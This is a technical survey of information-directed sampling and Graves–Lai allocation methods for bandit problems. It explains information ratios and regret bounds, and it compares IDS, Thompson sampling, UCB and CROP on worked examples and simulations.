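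### The information ratio

In each round, IDS needs two numbers for every action a, and both come from the posterior:

- the expected regret Δ(a), which is the expected reward of the best action, whichever that is, minus the expected reward of a;
- the information gain g(a), the expected fall in entropy from one play of a.

IDS may also mix actions, playing each with some probability. The expected regret Δ and gain g of a mix are the weighted averages over its actions. IDS finds the mix with the lowest information ratio,

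Ψ = Δ² / g,

and draws the next action from it. Russo and Van Roy describe this ratio as the squared regret per bit of information about the best action. A cheap action can have a low ratio although it reveals little, and an expensive one can have a low ratio if it reveals a lot.

The gains below are in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use log₂. One nat is 1.44 bits. Changing the unit multiplies every ratio by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the choice.

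When a mix gains no information, the ratio's denominator is zero. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) sets the ratio to zero in this case if the regret is also zero, and to infinity otherwise. Once the paying box is known, IDS therefore keeps opening it.

### Why two actions are enough

The hint example has 101 actions, so a mix has 101 probabilities, but Russo and Van Roy proved that a mix of at most two actions always attains the lowest ratio. We can plot each action as a point, with its regret on the horizontal axis and its gain on the vertical axis. Mixing actions averages their points, so the mixes fill the region that the points enclose. For any given regret, more gain lowers the ratio, so the best mix lies on the region's upper edge. This edge consists of straight lines between pairs of actions, and mixing the two actions at the ends of a line can reach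 any point on it.

For a single pair the calculation is short. Suppose the cheaper action has regret a and gain c, and the dearer one has b more regret and d more gain. If IDS plays the dearer action with probability q, the ratio is (a + bq)²/(c + dq). Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = a/b − 2c/d,

where a negative result means 0 and a result above 1 means 1. IDS solves this problem for every pair and keeps the pair with the lowest ratio. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same search in problems where the decision-maker first sees the circumstances of the round. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions, but Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, note that a mix within a constant factor of the lowest ratio takes time only in proportion to the number of actions.

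The randomness matters because a rule that depends only on current beliefs and never randomises can get stuck on one action forever, as Russo and Van Roy show with an example in which one action's reward is already known.

### Buying the hint, whatever the horizon

In the first round of the hint example, the hint removes all the uncertainty, so its information gain is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Opening a box reveals the reward with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves 99 possible boxes, so its expected gain is ln 100 − 0.99 × ln 99, or 0.056 nats.

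| First round | Expected regret | Gain in nats | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 0.99 | 0.056 | 17.5 |
| Buy the hint | 6 | 4.61 | 7.8 |
| Hint with probability 0.17, box otherwise | 1.86 | 0.84 | 4.1 |

The formula for q gives 0.99/5.01 − 2 × 0.056/4.55 = 0.173, so IDS buys the hint with a probability of about 17%. If it opens an empty box instead, this probability barely changes in the next round. The probability declines slowly to 14% with 50 unopened boxes and reaches zero with 15, close to the break-even point of 13.

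Over a long horizon, IDS has an expected regret of about 10.3. Thompson sampling has 49.5, and buying the hint at once has 6.

This calculation doesn't include the horizon. With three rounds left, buying the hint loses 6 and leaves at most two rounds in which to use it, while opening three boxes loses 2.94 on average. IDS still has a 17% chance of buying the hint in the first round and a 43% chance of buying it at some point in the three rounds, and it loses 4.6 on average. It may even buy the hint in the final round, when no later choices remain for the information to improve.

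With thousands of rounds left, 17% is too low. Each round of delay loses about one unit of reward and has only a 1% chance of finding the paying box, so the decision-maker should buy the hint immediately. IDS loses about 4.3 units more on average than buying immediately would. That loss is small relative to the reward available over thousands of rounds, whereas the loss from buying too eagerly is large relative to the three units available in three rounds.

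IDS is a stationary policy, one that depends on current beliefs and not on how many rounds remain. Russo and Van Roy defend this by pointing out that, early in a long problem, the Bayes-optimal choice for given beliefs hardly changes from one round to the next. A good stationary rule can therefore exist for that phase, but their argument doesn't show that IDS is that rule. In the hint example, the Bayes-optimal policy chooses the hint with probability 1 early on.

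### A bound on the regret

The main theoretical argument for the ratio is that a low ratio guarantees low regret. Suppose a method's ratio never exceeds some number λ. Its expected regret in round t is then at most √(λ g(t)), where g(t) is the gain in that round. Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

√λ × [√g(1) + … + √g(T)] ≤ √λ × √T × √[g(1) + … + g(T)].

The gains add up to the total expected fall in entropy. Entropy can't go below zero, so this total is at most H, the entropy at the start. Therefore

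expected regret ≤ √(λHT).

The proof works for any method, and Russo and Van Roy had already used it for Thompson sampling. If rewards span a range of at most 1, Thompson sampling's ratio is at most K/2 with K actions. To prove this, let p(a) be the probability that a is the best action, and let x(a) be p(a) times the amount by which the expected reward of a would rise if a were known to be the best. Thompson sampling's expected regret is the sum of the x(a), and its information gain is at least twice the sum of their squares, by Pinsker's inequality. The square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares, so the ratio is at most K/2. The bound is d/2 for linear problems with d features, and 1/2 when every action reveals what all the others would have earned.

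These limits also apply to IDS. It picks the mix of actions with the lowest ratio, and Thompson sampling's mix is one of the options, so for any given posterior IDS's ratio can't be higher than Thompson sampling's. This doesn't prove that IDS has less regret on every problem, since the two methods make different observations and so arrive at different posteriors.

The guarantee is loose. In the hint example, IDS's ratio stays below 4.6, which gives a regret bound of about 145 over 1,000 rounds, but its actual expected regret is about 10. Thompson sampling's ratio is at most 17.5, which gives a bound of 284, but its actual regret is 49.5.

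Zhou (2015), in *A Note on Information-Directed Sampling and Thompson Sampling*, objects that Russo and Van Roy don't explain why they chose this trade-off over the many others. One reason for squaring the regret is that small differences are hard to detect. If two actions differ by ε in average reward, choosing the wrong one loses ε, but a single noisy observation gives information on the order of ε². Regret divided by information gain would grow without limit as ε shrinks, whereas squared regret divided by information gain stays bounded.

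Uncertainty can also be measured in different ways. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, compared the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy. With K independent actions, the usual entropy gives a bound of √(½KT ln K) and Tsallis entropy gives √(2KT), which is lower when K is above 54. They proved that no argument based on the largest value of the ratio can remove the logarithm from the first bound. But in simulations with 100 actions and two million rounds, where the bounds differ by about 1,500, the two versions had nearly the same regret, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Devraj and colleagues found that the ratio starts near its worst value and falls steadily, which a bound based on the largest value can't reflect.

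### Which information counts

Russo and Van Roy designed IDS around three kinds of information that other rules handle badly.

The hint offers only indirect information, which is what an action reveals about other actions. In the paper's first example, IDS also picks the revealing action.

Cumulating information is useless until enough has built up. Suppose the earlier problem, in which one of 1,024 features matters, also has a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2. Halving still takes ten rounds, but none of the first nine tests makes any action better than the safe one. A rule that scores a test only by its effect on the next choice would give them no value. IDS counts the bit of entropy that each test removes, so it halves the features every round and never plays the safe action. Its ratio in the first round is 1.44, compared with 129 for Thompson sampling.

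IDS gives no value to information that doesn't help identify the best action. Suppose a shop can offer a customer any selection from 100 products, or all of them. The customer values one product at 1, another at 1/2, a third at 1/3 and so on, in an order the shop doesn't know, and takes the best product on offer. Offering everything always gives the maximum reward of 1, so the shop knows the best action from the start. The entropy of the best action is therefore already zero, and IDS offers everything in every round.

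Suppose the shop instead maximises the expected reward plus the information gained about the customer's entire ranking. Its first full offer reveals the favourite product. A second full offer would score 1, because it would reveal nothing new. Leaving out the favourite scores 1/2 for the reward plus ln 99 for the information, or 5.1 in total. So the shop starts to withhold the products its customer likes best to learn a ranking it doesn't need. The same thing happens with a smaller weight on the information if there are enough products.

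Sometimes there isn't enough time to learn which action is best. Lu and colleagues simulated a problem with 5,000 independent actions and 1,000 rounds, too few to try each action once. They had Thompson sampling look for any action whose average reward was within a chosen distance of the best. Increasing this distance reduced regret sharply at first, because there was less to learn, but then raised it again as the method chose worse actions. IDS can also use this kind of target, by measuring information gained about the target instead of about the best action.

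### Ten actions and a thousand rounds

Russo and Van Roy also tested IDS on problems where Thompson sampling and UCB were already known to work well. One test had ten independent actions, each giving a reward of 1 or 0, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran the simulation at least 1,000 times, with 1,000 rounds each time. Picking actions at random would give an average total regret of about 409 over the 1,000 rounds.

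| | Mean regret | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 35.6 | 51.9 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 8.5 | 20.1 | 40.5 | 47.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 46.4 | 53.9 |
| UCB-Tuned | 36.3 | 24.0 | 35.2 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 104.2 | 131.6 | 154.9 | 160.4 |

UCB-Tuned is a version of UCB1 that accounts for how much each action's rewards vary. IDS had the lowest mean regret, 36% below Thompson sampling's, and its median regret was about half of Thompson sampling's. This advantage almost disappeared in the worst runs, and Bayes-UCB had lower regret than IDS at the 95th percentile.

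The same pattern was stronger in a test with ten actions whose rewards had normally distributed noise. A faster version of IDS, which replaces the gain with a variance, had a mean regret of 58.4, compared with 69.1 for Thompson sampling. But its regret exceeded 158 in 5% of runs, compared with a threshold of 127 for Thompson sampling. IDS explores less in these problems, which usually lowers its regret, but it occasionally takes a long time to stop choosing a worse action.

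A third test used a linear problem with 30 actions and five features. The variance-based version of IDS had an average regret of 29.2, compared with 38.0 for Thompson sampling. An upper-confidence method with a constant tuned for this problem did about as well as IDS, at 29.1.

The first two tests show that a method built for problems like the hint example can also do well on ordinary ones. The improvement came from dividing the rounds differently among actions that all had some chance of being the best. Because the actions were independent, these tests provide no evidence about information-only actions.

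### The cost of computing it

Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the posterior, while IDS needs the expected regret and information gain of every action. For binary rewards, this means evaluating several integrals numerically. Zhou, who programmed IDS, considers this computation its main problem.

In Russo and Van Roy's timings with ten actions, information-directed sampling (IDS) took 11 milliseconds per decision and Thompson sampling took 25 microseconds, about 440 times less. With 70 actions, IDS took 186 milliseconds, while Thompson sampling's time hardly changed. Such delays would not matter to a doctor choosing a treatment, but they might matter for a website that serves many visitors every second.

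One shortcut replaces the integrals with samples. The decision-maker draws many models from the posterior, groups them by which action is best in each, and estimates all the probabilities by counting. This also works for complicated models, as long as the decision-maker can sample from the posterior. It still accounts for the whole outcome of each action, including the name that the hint reveals.

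The variance-based version goes further. In place of the gain, it uses

v(a) = the variance of the expected reward of a across the possible identities of the best action.

If knowing which action is best would considerably change the expected reward of action a, observing that reward gives a good deal of information about which action is best. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true gain is always at least 2v(a), and Russo and Van Roy proved that the limits of K/2 and d/2 on the information ratio still hold. In the binary test, this version had almost the same mean regret as full IDS, 18.1, but saved no time. It is more useful in linear problems, where v(a) has a simple formula. With 100 actions and 30 features, a decision based on 10,000 samples took 80 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for Thompson sampling.

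The variance-based version of IDS can neglect informative actions, the problem IDS was meant to fix. The hint earns −5 whichever box pays, so its variance is zero and this version never chooses it. Russo and Van Roy recommend this version only for some problems in which the decision-maker observes nothing except the reward, which rules out the hint example. But it also fails on their own revealing action, whose only outcome is its reward. With 100 ordinary actions, the revealing action's reward has a variance of 0.0034, because that reward is tiny for most values of θ, while an ordinary action's reward has a variance of 0.0099. Squared regret divided by variance is therefore 278 for the revealing action and 99 for an ordinary one, so the variance-based version starts by testing the ordinary actions, as Thompson sampling does. The guarantee still holds, because it allows much more regret than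 this.

### Changing the balance

Russo and Van Roy describe a version of IDS that minimises Δ² − λg, where the decision-maker sets λ to balance regret against information. A higher λ leads to more exploration. In the first round of the hint example, this version never buys the hint if λ is below 2.2 and always buys it if λ is above 13.2. A decision-maker could therefore choose λ to suit the horizon. But the regret bound doesn't show how, because it only requires λ to be at least as high as the largest information ratio, and it gets worse as λ increases.

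Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, built the length of the problem into the ratio itself. They assume that each round's reward counts for a little less than the previous one's, by a factor γ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Their version minimises

Δ^(1/α) / I^(1/α − 1), where I = (1 − γ)H + γg.

With α = 1/2, the first expression is the usual ratio with I in place of the gain. The rule is greedy when α = 1 and minimises Δ/I as α approaches 0. The term (1 − γ)H is the same for every action, so when the effective horizon is short, differences in information matter less and the rule becomes greedier.

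Hirling and colleagues tested this on problems with two coins and only two possible states of the world, which are simple enough for a computer to find the best plan almost exactly. If the two coins have the same bias and flipping either one is equally informative, the greedy rule is optimal and every version of IDS makes the same choices. If one coin is known to be fair, flipping it reveals nothing. The standard setting, α = 1/2, then returns to it too soon, and α = 0 comes closer to the best plan. Setting α = 0 also did better than α = 1/2 in most of the other problems they tried, although it sometimes explored too much. The best value of α depended on the coins and on γ.

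In the hint example, their formula solves much of the horizon problem. With α = 0, the rule buys the hint at once if the effective horizon is longer than about 6.5 rounds, and otherwise it opens a box. This is very close to the true break-even point, because the hint costs 6 and each round of searching costs about 1. With α = 1/2, the rule never buys the hint when the effective horizon is below about 13 rounds, and even at 100 rounds it buys the hint with a probability of only 15%. But γ describes a horizon that never gets closer, so in a problem with a fixed last round, the decision-maker would have to lower γ as that round approaches.

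### Versions for other problems

Standard IDS requires a prior, but frequentist versions use estimates and margins of error instead. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) describes one for linear bandits. This version measures an action's information gain by how different its reward would be under the nearest alternative models in which another action is best. With this measure, its long-run regret grows as slowly as that of any consistent method.

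*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) studies linear problems in which only s of the features matter, and it cubes the regret in the ratio instead of squaring it. It proves that this ratio can always be kept below 27s/C, where C measures how well the available actions can tell the features apart. The proof mixes a variant of Thompson sampling with actions chosen purely for what they reveal. The resulting regret bound grows like T^(2/3), which is faster than √T, but the limit on the ratio depends on s and not on the total number of features, so the guarantee is more useful when there are many features and few rounds.

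In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation in which later choices are made. An action that reveals nothing itself may therefore be worth taking because it leads to a situation where the decision-maker can learn something. Counting the information gained over the next several steps would capture this, but that amount depends on later actions, so the decision-maker couldn't evaluate one action at a time. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule called value-IDS, which defines an action's information gain as how much the decision-maker would learn from an imaginary, noisy reading of that action's long-run value.

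The largest application so far is in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model improves by learning which of two responses people prefer, and each comparison costs money. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) applied IDS to this problem. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried information-directed exploration at Google DeepMind on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their algorithm tracks the uncertainty in its estimates of response quality and uses it to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

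This tenfold saving comes from the whole algorithm, not just its choice of comparisons. Unlike the conventional method, the algorithm also updates the model continually as the comparisons come in, and it adds a small constant to the training signal to keep performance from collapsing. A larger model simulated the human choices. The experiment is good evidence that choosing comparisons carefully can work at this scale, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm would pick a response that could not be the best.

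IDS can also miss useful information when the best action changes over time. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) constructs a problem with six actions and 100 rounds in which all the rewards change after round 50. During the first half, the sixth action is never the best, but its average reward reveals which action will be best in the second half. Standard IDS counts only information about the currently best action, so it gives no incentive to play the sixth, and Thompson sampling gives none either.

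Song and colleagues' version counts information about the best actions of all future rounds. In their simulation, it lost more than the other methods in the first half because it spent rounds on the sixth action, but it lost almost nothing in the second half. They also proved that its worst-case bound is at most twice Thompson sampling's. In another example, the better of two actions is drawn afresh every round, so nothing learned in one round helps in later ones. Their version always plays the action with the higher average and earns 0.35 per round, while Thompson sampling keeps exploring and earns 0.325.

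Looking ahead in this way doesn't make the method sensitive to the remaining horizon in problems like the hint example. If the best action never changes, information about all future best actions is the same as information about the current one, so the gain from the hint is the same with two rounds left as with a thousand. It drops to zero only in the last round.

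## The case for computing the cheapest sufficient tests

IDS chooses an action each round by comparing each action's regret with the information it provides. Another line of research treats exploration as an allocation problem and calculates how often to play each action over the whole run so that the results rule out every other possible answer with the least total regret. The allocation includes an action that cannot be the best whenever that action provides the needed evidence with the least regret.

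### The Graves–Lai programme

In 1997 Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai turned the rule that evidence adds up over all actions into an optimisation problem. Take the true model as given, and call any other model a rival if a different action is best in it. Let Δ(a) be the reward lost by playing action a once, and let D(a, r) be the evidence that one play of a gives, on average, against rival r (the Kullback–Leibler divergence again). The programme looks for numbers n(a), none of them negative, that minimise

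n(1) Δ(1) + n(2) Δ(2) + …

while satisfying, for every rival r,

n(1) D(1, r) + n(2) D(2, r) + … ≥ 1.

Over T rounds, the decision-maker should play action a about n(a) × ln T times. If c is the lowest total that satisfies the constraints, every consistent method incurs regret of at least c ln T in the long run, and some methods achieve this bound. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, describe c as the least regret that someone who already knew the true model could incur while gathering enough evidence to certify the best action.

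Playing the best action adds no regret, so the programme doesn't limit how often it is played. These plays rule out every rival in which the best action's average reward would be different. Only rivals that leave this average unchanged need tests that add regret. With independent actions, each of these rivals changes a single action, and the programme reduces to the Lai–Robbins bound.

The programme can be hard to solve because each rival adds a constraint and there are usually infinitely many rivals. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* lists simpler forms for linear problems and for problems in which similar actions have similar rewards. Researchers are still adding to that list. *Multimodal Bandits* (2025) gives a practical algorithm for rewards with several peaks. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*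 (2026) covers players who choose from shared options in a fixed order of priority, and reduces the programme to a linear one that a computer can solve quickly. *Local Indices Are Not Enough* (2026) presents two families of methods that combine information from different actions and are optimal in the long run.

### Three actions, one of them clearly worse

The linear problem with actions A, B and C, in which B has by far the lowest reward, shows how the programme works. Lattimore and Szepesvári define it with two adjustable numbers, ε and α. C's average reward is ε lower than A's, and α determines how strongly C's reward depends on the unknown second weight. C's features are 1 − ε and αε. The features of A and B, the true weights (1 and 0) and the noise are the same as before.

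Let α be 2 and ε be 0.01, so C has features 0.99 and 0.02. A is the best action unless the second weight is above 1/2. Playing A gives information about only the first weight, so the closest model in which A is not the best action has weights of 1 and just over 1/2. With this kind of noise, the evidence from one play is half the squared difference between the action's rewards in the two models.

| | Testing with B | Testing with C |
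|---|---|---|
| Reward in the true model | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reward in the nearest rival | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evidence per play | 0.125 | 0.00005 |
| Plays needed | 8 × ln T | 20,000 × ln T |
| Loss per play | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total loss | 8 × ln T | 200 × ln T |

B provides the same evidence with a twenty-fifth of the regret, so the programme's solution uses only B. In general, for small ε, the constant is 2α² with B and 2/ε without it. Removing B, the worst action, therefore makes the problem much harder.

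An upper-confidence method stops playing B too soon, as in the earlier version of the problem. If B's bound is about √(2 ln T / n) after n plays, the method stops playing B after roughly 2 × ln T plays. (Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof allows up to 8 × ln T, to cover unlucky estimates.) Those 2 × ln T plays supply only a quarter of the evidence needed. The rest must come from C, which takes 15,000 × ln T plays and loses 150 × ln T. The total loss is about 152 × ln T, 19 times the minimum. Thompson sampling neglects B in the same way.

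With wider confidence bounds, the method would keep playing B for longer, but this doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the bound is √(w ln T / n), with width w. The method then plays B at most about 4w × ln T times. Lattimore and Szepesvári choose the problem after the width, setting α to 8w, so that ruling out the rival takes 128w² × ln T plays of B. As ε shrinks, the lowest possible regret stays at 128w² × ln T, while the method's regret grows in proportion to 1/ε.

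Researchers had already seen optimism fail in partial monitoring, where the decision-maker may not observe the reward of the chosen action. This example is stronger evidence against UCB and Thompson sampling because it is an ordinary linear problem with three actions and two unknown numbers.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also give a strategy that does reach the bound. It needs T in advance and has three phases:

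1. Play a small set of actions that together reveal all the weights, each about √(ln T) times.
2. Solve the programme for the estimated rewards and play each action as often as the solution requires.
3. If later estimates drift too far from the first ones, discard all the data and switch to UCB.

They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive", and the example shows why. With a million rounds, √(ln T) rounds up to 4. Four plays of B estimate the second weight with a standard error of 0.5, which is as large as the difference the method has to detect. The second phase may then start from a badly wrong allocation. The proof works because √(ln T) eventually becomes large, but even with 10¹⁰⁰ rounds it is only about 15.

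### Ten poor actions that spell out the best one

Before the first round, it was still possible that B was the best action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* adapts an example from earlier work, the cheating code, which illustrates the same point with actions that could never be the best.

Suppose there are 1,024 ordinary actions, with average rewards between 0 and 1, and ten actions that form the code. The ordinary actions are numbered from 0 to 1,023, so the number of the best one can be written with ten binary digits. Each code action corresponds to one of these digits, and its average reward is −1 if the digit is 1 and 0 if the digit is 0. The noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1.

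Playing each code action 109 times is enough to read all ten digits correctly with probability 99.9999%. This takes 1,090 rounds and loses at most 2 in each, so the regret is at most 2,180. The decision-maker then plays the best action for the rest of the run. Thompson sampling and UCB never use the code, so for them this is an ordinary problem with 1,024 actions. In the worst case, their regret is on the order of √(KT), which is 32,000 over a million rounds. Doubling the number of ordinary actions adds only one digit to the code but increases √(KT) by 41%.

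Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, use a variant that allows a comparison on one problem. The best ordinary action has an average reward of 1, and each of the others has 1 − ε. In each rival, one of those others has 1 + ε instead. The original best action still averages 1 in every rival, so playing it doesn't help rule out any of them. The code actions now earn 0 or 1/2.

With ε = 1/32, testing an ordinary action directly takes 512 × ln T plays and loses 16 × ln T. Each test rules out only one rival, so testing all 1,023 loses 16,368 × ln T. A code action needs only 8 × ln T plays, each losing at most 1. All ten code actions are necessary because some rivals differ from the truth in a single digit, so together they lose at most 80 × ln T, about 205 times less than testing every rival directly.

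### Working from the pessimistic model

The allocation depends on the true model, which the decision-maker doesn't know. The obvious approach is to solve the programme for the model that best fits the data, but Jun and Zhang show how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible models of five actions, with these average rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
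| Model F | **1.00** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Model G | 0.98 | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model H | 0.97 | 0.97 | **0.98** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Actions 4 and 5 are information-only actions, since neither is best in any model. Suppose H is true but G fits the early results best. The programme's solution for G is to play action 4, which distinguishes G from F. But action 4 has the same reward in G and H, so the decision-maker can play it forever without discovering the mistake. Most earlier methods avoid this problem by forcing a slowly growing number of plays of every action. This adds regret proportional to the number of actions, even if most of them reveal nothing useful.

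Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP (short for "crush optimism with pessimism"), avoids forced plays. In each round it

1. keeps the models that fit the data within a margin of error, and plays the best action if they all agree on it;
2. otherwise finds the optimistic model, whose best action has the highest reward;
3. among the models with a different best action, picks the pessimistic one, whose best action has the lowest reward;
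4. plays the informative actions that the programme recommends for the pessimistic model.

CROP tests the pessimistic model, which is H here, and rules it out if it is wrong. The programme recommends action 5 for H. If H is true, action 5 has an average reward of 0.25, which rules out F and G. If F or G is true, the average reward is 0, which rules out H. G then becomes the pessimistic model, and CROP plays action 4 to determine whether F or G is true.

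CROP has further rules for harder cases. Suppose a fourth model is the same as G except that action 5 earns 0.5. Both models have the same best action, but ruling out F means losing at least about 24 × ln T in reward in G and 4 × ln T in the fourth model, so the decision-maker needs to know which of the two is true. CROP plays action 5 to find out, using a weaker standard of proof so that the number of plays grows only in proportion to ln ln T. Jun and Zhang proved that a loss of this order is unavoidable in some problems. It grows extremely slowly, and ln ln T is only 2.6 for a million rounds.

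In the long run, CROP's regret stays within a constant factor of c ln T. On a cheating code with 2ᵈ ordinary actions, its regret grows like d² ln T, while the regret of methods with forced plays grows at least as fast as 2ᵈ + d ln T. For d = 20 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, CROP's regret is about 5,500 and theirs is more than a million. For d = 10 the two are about the same, so avoiding forced plays matters most when there are very many actions. Jun and Zhang's analysis requires a finite list of models and ignores the time needed to compute each choice.

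### Weighing regret against what a model would reveal

The decision-estimation coefficient, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains at length, leads to another way of choosing informative actions. It aims for a good worst-case guarantee over all the possible models, whereas the Graves–Lai programme finds the lowest long-run regret for each model separately. The method that uses it is called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round, the decision-maker fits a model to the data and considers possible mixes of actions. The score of a mix against any possible true model is

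expected regret − γ × expected squared difference from the fitted model's rewards.

The decision-maker picks the mix whose highest score against any model is as low as possible. That score is the coefficient, and γ is the weight on information. The main concern is a model in which the mix loses a lot of reward while the outcomes still look as expected. A model that would produce very different rewards from the fitted one is less of a concern, because the next few outcomes would reveal the error.

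In the cheating code with ten digits, a good mix plays the apparent best action most of the time and divides a share s of the rounds equally among the code actions. If the fitted model identifies the best action correctly, the mix loses at most 2s per round. If it doesn't, it also has at least one digit wrong, so the expected squared difference is at least s/10 and the score is at most 2 − γs/10. Setting s = 20/γ makes the first bound 40/γ and the second zero, so the coefficient is at most 40/γ. For 1,024 independent actions, the coefficient is about 256/γ.

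The regret over T rounds is at most

coefficient × T + γ × E,

where E is the total squared error of the fitted models. The first term falls as γ rises and the second term grows, so the best γ depends on the horizon. If E is 10, the best γ for the cheating code is 2√T.

| Rounds | γ | Share of rounds spent on the code | Expected rounds spent on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 50% | 200 |
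| 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

So a longer run has more tests in total, but they take up a smaller share of it. The horizon has a direct effect here, unlike in standard IDS. But the decision-maker sets γ once for the whole run, so they still have a 1% chance of choosing the code in the last of a million rounds, when the answer is no longer useful.

The guarantee is also weak in this example. Over a million rounds, it allows a regret of 40,000, while reading the code once and then stopping incurs at most 2,180. A refined version of the method has a regret bound that grows only with the number of digits, as does the regret from reading the code.

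### The three-action problem in simulation

*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* simulates the three-action problem with α = 2, ε = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1. Its version of IDS also reaches the Graves–Lai bound. Less noise reduces the number of tests needed, so the two constants fall from 8 and 200 to 0.8 and 20. (The paper gives 64 for the lower constant in its standard setting, but solving its own programme gives 8.) Over a million rounds, the long-run formulas then give a regret of about 11 when testing with B and 276 when testing with C alone.

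The regret of the linear version of UCB did keep growing too fast. Two versions of IDS reached the optimal growth rate after about 100,000 rounds, and SOLID, a method based directly on the Graves–Lai programme, reached it after about 10,000. All three ended with far less regret than UCB.

A version of SOLID modified to do better in short runs failed to reach the optimal rate, and the researchers could not explain why. The original SOLID also did worse than the other methods on random problems with six actions and 10,000 rounds, where IDS and UCB did about equally well. Reaching the optimal rate early in the three-action problem therefore did not indicate good performance on ordinary problems.

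Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, ran a similar test with ε at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, a million rounds and even less noise. Their LinIMED methods had much less regret than the linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, and one of them matched IDS. LinIMED doesn't solve the programme. It gives most actions a score equal to

(estimated shortfall)² / v − ln v,

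where v measures the uncertainty in the action's estimated reward, and plays the action with the lowest score. The shortfall is the difference between the action's estimated reward and the highest one. The first term resembles the information ratio, which Bian and Tan suspect is why the rule does well here. In this example, at least, a simple score captured much of the benefit of computing the allocation. Both sets of simulations used a problem that researchers had designed to make UCB and Thompson sampling fail, so they don't indicate how often the benefit would occur elsewhere.

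### When the perfect allocation loses to UCB

The strongest objection to this approach is that the programme minimises only the part of regret that grows with ln T. In the hint example, a single payout from the right box rules out every rival without adding regret, so c is zero. Searching the boxes has an average regret of 49.5 and buying the hint has 6, but neither grows with T. The two are therefore equally good by the programme's measure, although buying the hint is clearly better over a thousand rounds.

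When c is positive, the opposite mistake is possible. In short runs, playing C throughout loses less than following the allocation, as in the earlier version of the three-action problem. With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the run must last about 7,100 rounds before the allocation does better.

Jun and Zhang develop this into a general objection. They imagine an oracle that knows the true model and follows the ideal allocation. In round t, the oracle plays any informative action a that it has played at most n(a) × ln t times. If there is none, it plays the best action. Methods designed to reach the Graves–Lai bound are meant to imitate this oracle. In the variant of the cheating code with ε = 1/32, the oracle plays only code actions for about the first 500 rounds and can lose about 500. If UCB doesn't play the code actions, it loses at most 1/32 per round, or about 16 over the same rounds.

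In the worst case, the oracle's regret can even grow in proportion to T. Consider a version of the three-action problem in which T is 10,000, α is 100 and ε is 0.00005. C now beats A if the second weight is above just 1/100, and ruling this out takes 20,000 × ln T plays of B, which is more than the number of rounds. The oracle therefore plays B in every round and loses 10,000, whereas playing C throughout would lose 0.5. Better estimates could not reduce the oracle's loss, because it already knows which action is best and loses reward by running tests that lose more than they can save in the rounds available.

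There is also some evidence of this from simulation. Jun and Zhang cite one by Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári in which a method designed to reach the bound did worse than an optimistic one for about the first 2,000 rounds.

One reply is to check whether the tests would reduce regret before starting them. Jun and Zhang point out that this is easy in their cheating-code problem if the decision-maker knows the number of rounds, T. Using the code incurs regret of up to 80 × ln T, whereas ignoring it and playing ordinary actions incurs at most T/32. The code is therefore worth using only if there are more than about 26,000 rounds. If T is unknown, the decision-maker can run UCB for 26,000 rounds, then discard the data and begin the oracle's tests. This guarantees regret of at most twice the smaller of the two bounds, whenever the run ends.

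Both versions of this reply require the decision-maker to know ε, the difference between the best ordinary action and the rest. If ε is unknown, the decision-maker has to work out from the rewards when testing becomes worthwhile. Jun and Zhang left open whether a general method could both reach the Graves–Lai rate and never do worse than UCB.

Another reply is that a method can aim for the bound while avoiding the oracle's linear regret. The version of IDS in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* has regret of at most order d√T ln T on every linear problem with d features, and its regret still approaches c ln T in the long run. But the other terms in the long-run bound can grow exponentially as the difference between the best two actions shrinks, so the proof may guarantee the optimal rate only after an enormous number of rounds.

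### Finding out which action is informative

Unlike the oracle, a real decision-maker first has to find out which tests to run. Wagenmaker and Foster show that this can sacrifice far more reward than running the tests. In their example there are A ordinary actions and N informants, and consulting an informant earns nothing. One informant names the best action at least 90% of the time, while the others name actions at random. The decision-maker doesn't know which informant is reliable.

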